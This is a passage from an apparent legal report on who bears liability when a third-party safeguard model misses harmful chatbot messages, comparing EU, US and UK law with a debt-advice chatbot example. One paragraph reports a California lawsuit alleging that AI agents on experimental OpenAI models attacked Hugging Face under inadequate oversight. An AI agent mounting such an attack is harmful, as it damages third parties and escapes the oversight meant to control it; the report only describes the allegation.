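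The original provider must then help the new one. Under the Digital Omnibus, this help includes technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". A developer that knew its safeguard system missed indirect hints of suicide would have to disclose this, though the Act still protects trade secrets. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which it can do with one sentence in its terms.

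The article's fourth paragraph contains the rule that best fits a third-party safeguard model. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a part of it must have a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Digital Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of parts, so a supplier can no longer argue that a model on its own falls outside the rule. The AI Office, which supervises AI for the European Commission, may publish voluntary contract terms, and these would help a small company without a lawyer.

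The Digital Omnibus also introduced fines for breaking these rules, but they may not apply to every supplier. The new clause covers the duties of "providers and operators". The Act defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, and no other category of operator clearly covers a firm that supplies only a narrow model. A literal reading could mean that the small company can be fined for a missing agreement but the developer of the safeguard model cannot, though a court might well read the clause more broadly.

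Suppliers who make tools or components public under a free and open-source licence don't need a written agreement. This exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. The Apache licence of gpt-oss-safeguard is clearly free and open-source, but Meta's licence for Llama Guard probably isn't, because it forbids certain uses.

CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often much more complex than the roles defined in the Act. For example, LionGuard 2 depends on an OpenAI model. A company that built LionGuard 2 into a high-risk system would need an agreement with the classifier's supplier, but it is less clear whether it would also need one with OpenAI. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that, for AI agents, disclosure duties on providers do not solve the problem of responsibility split among many parties. The Commission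 has planned guidelines on the value-chain rules, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

The debt-advice company can't use any of this at present. Its chatbot is probably not high-risk, and even a high-risk provider can't invoke Article 25 before December 2027.

### Is a safeguard model a general-purpose model?

Article 53 offers another way to get information, regardless of risk. The provider of a general-purpose AI model must give companies that build on it documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations. The supplier of the rented chat model clearly owes the debt-advice company this documentation. The developer of the safeguard model owes it only if that model is also general-purpose, meaning it shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

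The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a working test. A model is likely to qualify if its developer used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. For language models, engineers estimate the number of operations like this:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The estimate agrees with an example from the Commission's guidelines, described in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10²² operations, just below the threshold. By the same formula, a model with 12 billion parameters, the size of Llama Guard 4, crosses the threshold after 1.4 trillion tokens, a modest amount by current standards. A classifier with 395 million parameters, like the one Na trained, would need 42 trillion tokens to cross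 it.

The larger safeguard models may well meet the size threshold, especially if regulators count the training of the underlying language model. But Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that a model above the threshold can fall outside the definition of a general-purpose AI model, and one below it can fall inside. Models with a defined task, such as modelling the weather, are likely to be outside, and a model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" with a category code has a defined task, whatever its size.

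The case for calling gpt-oss-safeguard general-purpose is stronger. It writes out its reasoning, applies rules on any subject, and can hold a conversation, although OpenAI advises against using it as a chatbot. But Article 53 exempts models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights, unless they are among the most capable models, which the Act says pose systemic risk. So even if gpt-oss-safeguard counts as general-purpose, OpenAI owes no documentation under this article.

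The duty to inform therefore does not cover most safeguard models. Narrow models fall outside it, and many of the more general ones are exempt because they are open. The duty would apply if the debt-advice company used a second rented chat model as its filter, since that model would be both closed and general. Oddly, the company may have a stronger right to documentation for that chat model than for a model designed as a safeguard.

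### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. The injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. It treats AI developers as manufacturers. A chatbot launched earlier stays under the 1985 directive, which didn't mention software, though a substantial modification can make it count as a new product.

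EU governments must write the directive into national law by the same date, and EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the measures each state has reported. The debt-advice company should look up its own country's law. If a state is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a family can't enforce the directive itself against a private company.

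Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data, but not for purely financial loss. A user who loses €5,000 because the chatbot gave wrong advice about a court claim has to rely on contract or negligence law instead. The family of a user who died could use the directive if they could connect the death to a defect.

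A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges consider, among other things, how people will foreseeably use the product and whether it continues to learn after its release, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They also consider the particular needs of the intended users and whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to prevent it. These two factors could count heavily against a filter meant to detect people at risk of suicide.

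One miss doesn't automatically prove a defect, because nobody can reasonably expect a classifier to catch everything. The company's promises would affect what a court thought users could expect. Users would expect much more from a company that says on its website "our system alerts a trained adviser if you are in danger" than from one that tells them to call a crisis line.

The family would also have to show that the failure caused the death, which is very hard because a call from a member of staff might not have saved the man. Under the directive, a court can presume a defect or its link to the harm if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company then has to rebut the presumption. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. A company is therefore in a better position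 if it has kept a record of scores, thresholds and errors.

### The supplier's liability and its defences

The debt-advice company would be the manufacturer of the chatbot. The developer of the safeguard model could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component that made the chatbot defective. A component can be software or an online service that the product needs for one of its functions. If both firms are liable, the family can claim the full amount from either one.

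A component maker has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the larger product or in instructions from that product's manufacturer. This defence would usually cover a case missed because an error message was ignored, and often one missed because the supplier never offered the relevant category. It wouldn't help a developer whose model failed to apply its own clear definition. Manufacturers can also normally escape liability if a defect probably arose after they released the product, but not if it came from a software update under their control. A host whose model upgrade stops customers' thresholds from working properly therefore can't defend itself by showing that the original version worked. It could still argue that the customer should have adjusted the threshold, especially if it had announced the change.

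Under the same rule, a manufacturer that can still update its software remains liable for the result if it fails to supply an update needed for safety.

A developer may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though individual member states can restrict this defence. The defence looks weak when a classifier misses a hint of suicide. Even if the developer could not have predicted that particular message, researchers have known for years that classifiers miss harmful messages.

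The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes such a classifier isn't liable under it. A company that builds the classifier into a commercial product is liable for the classifier's defects and can't use the directive to pass the claim on to the volunteer.

Software doesn't qualify for the exemption just because it is free. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, but it isn't open-source, and OpenAI offers it as part of a business. gpt-oss-safeguard is harder to judge. OpenAI asks for neither money nor personal data from people who download it, which favours the exemption. But OpenAI is a commercial company and may benefit if customers build on its technology. The directive doesn't say clearly how much such an indirect benefit matters.

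A manufacturer that pays compensation can normally seek a contribution from the maker of the defective component. If that component is software and its maker is a small or micro enterprise, the two can agree in their contract that the manufacturer gives up this right. This exception would protect the debt-advice company if it sold its chatbot software to a bank for use in the bank's app. It does not help the company as a customer of OpenAI or Amazon, which are far too large to qualify.

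### When the chatbot's own words are false

The Regional Court of Munich has considered a different kind of error, in which an AI system makes a false statement. On 28 May 2026 it granted an injunction against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's search results. The summaries had spread false claims about two local publishers, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) explains that the system had confused the publishers with disreputable companies and linked them to scams.

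Search engines in Germany have long had some protection from liability for the pages they list. The Munich court refused to extend it to Google's AI Overviews for three reasons, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026): the summaries use their own words, they contained claims that appeared in no source, and the victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. Google could be fined up to €250,000 for each violation. According to The Decoder, the court rejected Google's argument that people can check the sources for themselves.

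The reasoning fits a chatbot well. Suppose the debt-advice chatbot tells a user that a lawful debt collector is a fraud. The chatbot composed that sentence, so the company could hardly claim to be a neutral host of someone else's words. A notice that AI can make mistakes might not help much either, since Google's similar argument failed. The company also couldn't defend itself by blaming an output check that missed the statement, because German courts can grant an injunction without finding anyone at fault.

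It is less certain who would be liable for a rented model's output. The Next Web's *A German court says Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* describes the ruling as placing responsibility on the company that built the system. Google both built the model and published the answers, so the court didn't have to decide which role carries the responsibility. The debt collector would most likely sue the debt-advice company, whose name is on the chatbot, and a court following the Munich reasoning would probably accept that.

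The ruling is also a preliminary decision by a regional court, and Google was preparing to appeal it in June 2026. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, stresses that the court applied an unusual theory of liability to an ordinary falsehood, which gives reason to expect close examination by higher courts. The decision offers little to the family of the man whose message the filter missed, because the chatbot gave him accurate tips about a credit card and their complaint is that nobody at the company noticed his message.

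### When users post the content

A community forum is much safer legally than a chatbot because the forum stores other people's words. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting service is not liable for illegal posts it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it learns of them. The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users post. A forum therefore doesn't break the law merely because its third-party filter misses a scam. The AI Act leaves these liability rules unchanged.

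The Digital Services Act has more requirements for content that a filter removes. A forum must describe its moderation tools in its terms, including any automated decisions. When it removes a post or suspends a user, it must tell the user why and whether software detected the post or made the decision. These duties apply to forums of every size. A small forum using a safeguard model must therefore record which removals began with a flag from the model, even if a moderator confirmed them.

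Larger services must also publish an annual report that includes indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. The service that uses the tool has this duty and can't simply leave it to the developer of its safeguard model. Platforms must also let users challenge a removal, and they can't rely on software alone to decide complaints.

Small companies don't have to publish the report or run the complaints system. To count as small, a company must have fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or total assets. The exemption is sensible for a ten-person forum, but it means the law doesn't require the companies least likely to measure their filter's errors to do so.

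Most of these rules won't affect the debt-advice chatbot, whose conversations are private and whose answers come from the company itself. They would matter if the company opened a public forum where people in debt could help one another. Even as a small host, it would then also have to tell the police if staff learned of information suggesting a crime that threatened somebody's life or safety, such as a violent lender's plan to attack a borrower. A message that the filter missed and nobody read wouldn't trigger this duty, but one in the review queue might, once a member of staff had opened it.

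### The debt-advice company with a paid service

Suppose the company launches its chatbot in 2027 with a paid safeguard service from a large cloud provider. A user says plainly that he intends to kill himself. The safeguard model fails to flag the statement, although the supplier's definition covers such statements, and the man dies. His family sues, and a court awards €200,000.

The AI Act is of little help here. The chatbot is not high-risk, so the supplier did not have to sign an agreement about the safeguard model's weaknesses, and the model is probably too narrow to count as general-purpose. The company had only the documentation that the supplier chose to publish.

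Under the Product Liability Directive, the family can claim the whole €200,000 from the debt-advice company, from the supplier, or partly from each. The supplier's liability cap does not affect the family's claim, because the directive forbids companies from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured person.

The cap may still apply between the two companies. If the family collects from the debt-advice company, national law decides whether the company can recover more from the supplier than the cap, which might be a few hundred euros. If the family collects from the supplier, the supplier may demand the money back from the company under an indemnity like the one in OpenAI's terms. The directive protects the family fairly well but leaves a ten-person company exposed to a loss that the supplier's model caused. Before signing, the company should ask the supplier to exclude failures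 of its own model from the indemnity, although a large supplier may refuse.

### The same company with free open weights

If the company downloads gpt-oss-safeguard and runs it on its own machine, the family's claim against the company is the same as before, since the company made the chatbot and chose to build the model into it. The family has no claim against OpenAI under the directive if OpenAI released the model outside a commercial activity. The family would have to convince a court that the release was commercial before OpenAI could be liable as a component maker. The company would have even less hope of recovering its money, because the Apache licence excludes nearly all liability.

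Running the model also makes the company responsible for more. The company controls the updates, so a court could hold it liable for not installing a corrected version that OpenAI had published. Retraining the model probably wouldn't make the company the provider of a general-purpose model, since the Commission's guidelines suggest that a modification must use about a third of the original training computation to do so. But if the retraining introduced the defect, OpenAI could reasonably say that the model it released didn't have that defect.

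If the company rents the same open weights from a host, the family could have another company to sue. The host sells access as a business, so it can't easily claim the exemption for non-commercial software, even if the original developer can. A court might treat the host as a manufacturer or only as a distributor, depending on whether the host modified the model or sold it under its own name.

An EU company that prefers Llama Guard 4 has to check whether it may use the model. Llama Guard 4 reads images as well as text, and under the Llama 4 use policy, Meta does not license multimodal models to companies whose main place of business is in the EU.

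The paid service is therefore legally safer for the family and perhaps slightly safer for the company, because a solvent supplier might share the cost. This advantage is too uncertain to justify choosing a model with lower recall. If a model with free weights catches more people in danger, the company should probably use it and buy liability insurance that expressly covers its chatbot.

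## Who is legally responsible in the United States and the United Kingdom?

Suppose the debt-advice company serves users in both the United States and the United Kingdom, still using a safeguard model built by another company. The United States has no national counterpart to the EU's AI Act or its Product Liability Directive. If the man whose message slipped past the filter had lived in Florida or California, his family would rely mainly on state law about negligence and defective products, which judges developed for goods such as car parts. In the United Kingdom, regulators' rules apply mostly to the company that deals with the public.

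### Section 230 and filters that block too much

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, shields online services from many lawsuits over other people's content. The law professor Goldman explains in *Terrible Ninth Circuit 230(c)(2) Ruling Will Make the Internet More Dangerous* that paragraph (c)(1) roughly covers decisions to leave a user's post up. An American forum is therefore usually protected from claims that its third-party filter missed a scam.

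Paragraph (c)(2)(B) protects whoever supplied the filter. Under the wording that the law firm Sunstein quotes, providers and users of an "interactive computer service" are not liable for making available "the technical means to restrict access" to objectionable material.

The leading case is *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc* (2009), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Zango, an adware company, sued after Kaspersky's security software blocked its programs, and the court ruled for Kaspersky. According to FindLaw, the holding protects suppliers of tools that "filter, screen, allow, or disallow content" that the supplier or the user considers objectionable. A moderation classifier fits that description well.

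The same court, the Ninth Circuit, limited the protection in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019). Malwarebytes had labelled a competitor's programs "potentially unwanted" and quarantined them. The judges held that a supplier loses its immunity if it blocks something for anticompetitive reasons. A supplier without immunity can still win, however. After two more years of litigation, the trial court dismissed Enigma's claims on their merits (Goldman, 2021, *As Expected, Malwarebytes Defeats Enigma’s Lawsuit Without Section 230’s Help*). The Ninth Circuit revived some of them in 2023.

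Suppose the debt-advice company opens a forum, and its third-party filter keeps blocking posts from an honest debt-management firm as scams. If that firm sued the filter's supplier, the claim would probably fail under *Zango*. The claim would get further under *Enigma* if the supplier also sold debt management and had blocked the firm to win over its clients.

A complaint about a missed message is different, because the filter restricted nothing. The supplier could argue from the literal wording that it made a filter available and that the family is suing it for doing so. The family would reply that Congress wanted to protect companies that block content, and that they are suing over a tool that failed to work. The family's reading seems better, but both appeals concerned software that had blocked too much, so neither settles the question.

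The protection may also depend on how the company accesses the model. To qualify, a supplier must provide or enable access by multiple users to a computer server. Goldman, in *Anti-Spyware Company Protected by 47 USC 230(c)(2)*, questions how well this fits security software, which typically contacts its maker's server only to fetch updates. OpenAI's moderation endpoint easily meets the server requirement. A copy of gpt-oss-safeguard running on the company's own machine never needs to contact OpenAI, so OpenAI has a weaker claim to immunity for that model.

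### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The closest American case to the missed message is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking to chatbot characters on the Character.AI app. She sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, which had supplied the company with cloud computing. Google had also employed the founders before they started the company, and it rehired them in 2024.

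On 21 May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling shows which claims could succeed in law but doesn't establish what Google or Character Technologies did.

The judge treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, for example that it did not check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content. Complaints about the ideas or expressions in the conversations fell outside product liability. The debt-advice user's family could argue that a filter that doesn't work is a design fault, but they would have more trouble suing over the chatbot's credit-card tips. American courts are split on whether online platforms are products at all.

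The family would also need to show that the company owed the man a duty. In Florida, a defendant is normally not liable for another person's suicide unless it had custody or control of that person. The judge nevertheless found a duty because the defendants, by releasing the app, had created a foreseeable risk of harm that they could control. The debt-advice company could argue that its chatbot did not cause the man's debts or despair. His family might answer that the company invited desperate people to confide in software and knew that nobody would read most of what they wrote. The supplier of the filter has a better defence than the debt-advice company or the app's defendants, because a filter with a recall of 80% reduces the risk.

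The defendants also claimed First Amendment protection, but the judge was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She drew on an opinion by Justice Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett asked, without deciding, whether a platform makes an expressive choice of its own when it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leaves the tool to decide what is hateful. The question matters to companies that use a supplier's moderation, because a forum that writes its own policy could probably show such a choice more easily than one that accepts the supplier's categories.

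### Google as a supplier of components

Garcia's claim against Google relied on the component-parts rule. In the form the judge applied, a supplier can be liable for harm done by somebody else's finished product in two situations:

- The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

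The judge let the component claim against Google proceed because Garcia alleged that the model was first built at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without Google's processors. The judge wrote that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public.

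The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted the app's maker to proceed. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it, and routine business services don't count as substantial help. Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' specific needs.

No jury considered these claims. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a filing of 7 January 2026 showed Garcia had settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. The ruling is therefore one trial judge's view of how far up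 the supply chain liability can extend, and other courts don't have to follow it.

### Is a safeguard model a defective component?

Suppose first that the debt-advice company uses a safeguard model supplied for general use. The developer could be liable if the model itself is defective. A bug that made the model return "safe" for every message containing an emoji could well be a defect. An ordinary miss is much harder to call a defect if the developer has published a recall of 69%, or if the miss is in a category the developer never offered. The second situation hardly arises, because a developer that publishes a model for anyone to use has taken no part in designing the chatbot.

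The judge's remark about public technology protects developers of open-weight models less than it might seem to, because she was discussing technology similar to Google's. A company that downloads Llama Guard 4 puts Meta's actual model into its product. The remark would better protect a developer whose published method someone else copied.

Now suppose a supplier adapts its model for the company by training it on the company's messages, setting the threshold at 0.8 and writing the code that decides what happens after a flag. At that threshold, the model doesn't flag most hints of suicide. Even if the model works as its developer intended, the supplier has helped design a chatbot that misses people in danger, so the family could use the second part of the rule.

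Adapting the model alone might not count as substantial participation. The judge contrasted Google's alleged role with an earlier case in which Johnson Controls had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. The court in that case found no substantial participation, because most components are made to work within a finished product. A supplier that only trained the model to the company's specification could make the same argument. A supplier that chooses the threshold and decides who sees the flags participates more, because those choices shape how the chatbot itself behaves.

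### Negligent undertaking

The family could also argue that the supplier took on the job of protecting users and did it carelessly. Most American courts follow a rule from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of case law. It applies to anyone who undertakes a service for another party, paid or unpaid, that they should recognise as necessary to protect a third person. If they fail to take reasonable care, they are liable for physical harm to that person when one of these conditions is met:

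- Their carelessness increased the risk.
- They had taken over a duty that their customer owed to the third person.
- The harm happened because the customer or the third person relied on them.

A general-purpose model rarely fits this rule. A developer that publishes a model online has not undertaken to protect a debt adviser's clients, whom it doesn't know about. OpenAI's moderation endpoint fits better, since OpenAI performs a service every time it scores a message, and the rule covers free services. But OpenAI tells customers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, which makes it hard to argue that it took over the job of protecting their users. The filter also doesn't increase the risk if the company would otherwise have had no filter.

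The case against a supplier that adapted its model could be strong. Suppose the company used to have an employee read every conversation that mentioned a court letter. The supplier promises a model that will recognise suicidal clients, so the company moves the employee to other work, but the supplier installs the wrong version by mistake. Because the company relied on the promise when it dropped that precaution, the man's family could sue the supplier directly, even without a contract. They would still have to prove carelessness, because the rule doesn't make a supplier guarantee that it will catch every message.

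The company can take on the same kind of duty if its website promises a call from an adviser and a user relies on that promise instead of ringing a crisis line.

These two rules give suppliers a reason to help their customers less. A supplier that studies a customer's users, tunes the model and advises on thresholds will probably catch more people in danger, but it also exposes itself to more lawsuits than one that only publishes the model file. Small companies need this help most, and they have little to offer a supplier in return for the extra risk.

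Suppliers may also face claims under discrimination law. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California in 2024 let a claim proceed that the supplier of an AI tool for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. That theory could matter if a company let a third-party model decide whom to ban or turn away, but it has little to do with a model failing to catch a message.

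### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, by AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and seeks court orders, repayment of money, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI responded that it had published a detailed technical report and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles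 it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

The case is less than three weeks old, and its allegations are unproven. It also offers little guidance on responsibility along a supply chain, because the alleged harm came from OpenAI's own experiments and involved no product built by a customer. A victory for California would not settle who is legally responsible when a deployer's third-party filter misses a message.

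A state could bring a similar case over misleading statements against a developer that made false claims about what its safeguard model recognises. The liability cap in the developer's contracts would not protect it, because the state never agreed to those contracts.

### State laws that bind the operator

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that make companion chatbots available to people in California, regardless of who built the chatbots' filters. It defines companion chatbots as systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The company must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish the protocol on its website. From July 2027 it must also report each year how many referrals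 it made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

An operator can use a third-party model to recognise suicidal users, but it can't transfer its legal duty to the supplier. Failing to recognise one such user doesn't necessarily break the law, which requires a protocol but doesn't set a minimum recall. An operator that never tested whether the model recognised suicidal users would have a harder time defending its protocol.

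The debt-advice chatbot probably does not count as a companion under the law, because it answers questions about creditors and the law excludes bots used only for customer service. That could change if the company programmed it to remember each client, ask every Friday how they are coping and chat about their week.

AB 316, which took effect on the same day, applies more broadly. It prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The debt-advice company therefore couldn't defend itself by saying that the safeguard model had made the decision. It could still argue that the miss didn't cause the death, that the death wasn't foreseeable, or that the supplier was partly at fault.

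Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. SB 26-189 repealed the Act on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law covers technology that influences important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, insurance and lending. Developers must tell deployers about intended uses and known limitations, according to 葉's *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (2026). In a state discrimination case, the developer and the deployer share liability according to their fault, and the developer is liable only if the deployer used the technology as intended. Individuals can't sue under the new law itself, and until 2030 companies usually have 60 days to correct a violation.

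This is close to the division of responsibility that Reed and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't cover the missed message, because sending a conversation to a member of staff is not a decision about somebody's loan or job. It would be much more likely to cover an online lender that used a third-party fraud classifier to reject applicants.

The law's duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that the state had suspended enforcement after xAI challenged the earlier Act. But *A view from DC* still gave the January date in late November, so a company should prepare for it.

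Colorado also has a law on conversational AI, HB 26-1263, which a chatbot company should read first. The attorney general's draft rules cover both laws. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, says the rules come with an assurance that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that the assurance doesn't bind the state later and asks for at least twelve months to comply. The privacy group EPIC and two other campaign groups want stronger rules.

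U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people injured by an AI system sue its developer for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also stop developers from using their contracts with deployers to escape or unreasonably limit this liability. That protection would help a ten-person company more than anything in current American law. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

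### Whom the Online Safety Act binds

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 puts its duties on the provider of an online service, which for a forum means the company that controls who can use it. The Act covers search engines, services that publish pornography, and services where users can encounter one another's content. It also applies to foreign companies that have many UK users or target the UK. A firm that only supplies a safeguard model to a forum is not the forum's provider, so it has no duty under the Act to make the model work.

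Ofcom, the regulator, expects a forum to have a moderation system that reviews suspected illegal content and removes it quickly. The forum can buy that system from another company, but it keeps the legal duty. Ofcom takes the same approach to age checks, so a service that buys them from a specialist remains responsible for whether they work. The forum's terms must also explain what kind of automated detection it uses to meet its duties on illegal content and how that detection works, so the forum needs this information from its supplier.

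A service does not automatically breach the Act when its filter misses a post. Reed and colleagues classify the Act's duties as duties of care and skill, which a service meets mainly through good systems for finding and reducing risks. Ofcom would want to know whether the forum had assessed its risks, chosen a suitable filter and checked the results. A forum for people in debt would find it difficult to defend buying a filter with no fraud category if it had identified loan fraud as a serious risk.

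The Online Safety Act does not exempt small services. Even a ten-person forum must carry out a written risk assessment, name somebody responsible for compliance and handle complaints. The Act does take a provider's size and capacity into account, and Ofcom reserves many of its more demanding measures for services with several serious risks or more than seven million monthly UK users. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but Ofcom must keep penalties proportionate, so a small forum would not normally face a fine near the maximum.

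### Which chatbots are covered?

Ofcom explained in 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with other users on the service, or if they can create chatbots for others to use. The Act also covers chatbots that search multiple websites or databases, and those that can generate pornography. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time and does none of these things fell outside the Act as Parliament passed it.

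The debt-advice chatbot belongs to this last group. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots, so the company should check whether the change has taken effect before assuming that they don't apply to its chatbot. Even then, the duties would not cover a man's message that his family would manage better without him, or tips for repaying a credit card, because neither is illegal.

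### The financial regulator

Debt advisers in the UK have a stricter regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). They normally need its authorisation to advise people on consumer debts, and its Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers. A firm that outsources work is still responsible for meeting its obligations to the FCA.

The FCA sets outcomes that firms must achieve, and in theory the reason for a failure doesn't matter. In practice, Reed and colleagues find that regulators publish guidance and often treat firms that followed it more leniently, which puts the standard somewhere between reasonable care and a guarantee. They judged from the FCA's earlier publications that it was unlikely to accept an AI system's autonomy as an excuse, though the Mills Review, a 2026 report for the regulator, left the question to future reform.

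They also point out that regulation can discourage monitoring, because a firm that monitors closely collects evidence against itself. A debt adviser that samples the messages its filter passed, for example, will have a list of what the filter missed. It should still sample them, because looking for misses and lowering its threshold would help it show that it took care. If it never looked, it could only say that it didn't know.

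The UK may soon regulate a few of the largest suppliers directly. Reed and colleagues expected the government to designate major AI providers as "critical third parties" to the financial system by the end of 2026. These firms would have governance duties similar to those of the banks they serve. The regime exists to protect the financial system, so it is unlikely to cover a developer whose only financial customers are small debt advisers.

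### What the company can pass to its supplier

The man's family would probably sue for negligence, since neither the Online Safety Act nor the FCA's rules would by themselves compensate them. English law rarely requires one party to prevent another's suicide, but a company can take on such a duty by promising help, much as it can in the United States. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers pay for harm from defective goods without proof of carelessness, but it is unsettled whether software supplied over the internet counts as goods.

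| What the company wants to pass on | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Its duties to regulators | No. Laws such as SB 243 bind the operator | No. The Online Safety Act binds the provider, and the FCA's rules bind the authorised firm |
| Fault for a miss | Partly, if the supplier was careless or its model was defective | Partly, if the supplier was also liable to the family |
| The cost of compensation | Usually only up to the contract's cap | Usually only up to the cap, though a court can reject an unreasonable one |
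| Claims over wrongly blocked posts | Rarely necessary, because Section 230 usually protects both firms | Only as far as the contract allows, since there is no equivalent immunity |

British companies have somewhat better protection against one-sided terms than American ones. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a supplier that relies on its standard terms to limit its liability for negligence may have to show that the limit is reasonable. The test may not apply if the contract is governed by foreign law, and many large AI suppliers are American. American courts generally enforce limits on liability between businesses, with exceptions for gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing.

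As in the EU, the cap doesn't bind the family, who can sue the supplier for the full amount if they can show that it owed the man a duty or supplied a defective component. The company may then have to reimburse the supplier under an indemnity. English courts have allowed one business to shift liability for a death to another business in this way, and American courts often do too if the wording is clear.

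## What should the developers of safeguard models document?

The law rarely requires developers of safeguard models to tell customers about the models' weaknesses, so the debt-advice company depends on what its supplier chooses to publish. The supplier may publish an information sheet, a technical report or a model card, which is a short document describing a model's purpose, test results and limits. The documents for well-known safeguard models leave out much of what the company would need to prevent a miss.

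### OpenAI's information sheet

In June 2026 OpenAI published a four-page information sheet on omni-moderation, the model behind its free moderation endpoint. The most useful part is the list of 13 categories, because OpenAI settles some borderline cases in the definitions. For example, hateful remarks about a group such as chess players count as harassment, and sex education doesn't count as sexual content. The list also shows that only six categories work on images. Sexual content involving minors isn't one of them, though a forum whose members post photographs could easily assume it is.

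OpenAI reports accuracy as one number per category, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). To compute it, researchers sort the test messages by score and lower the threshold past them one at a time, recording precision and recall at each step. They plot precision against recall and measure the area under the curve. Suppose five messages, from the highest score to the lowest, are harmful, harmless, harmful, harmless and harmless. Precision is 1 when the threshold passes the first harmful message and 2/3 when it passes the second. A common estimate of AUPRC is the average of these two, 0.83. A model that ranked both harmful messages at the top would get 1.

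These are some of OpenAI's results for text:

| Category | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.950 |
| Violence | 0.875 |
| Self-harm/intent | 0.826 |
| Illicit | 0.747 |
| Self-harm/instructions | 0.673 |
| Harassment/threatening | 0.637 |

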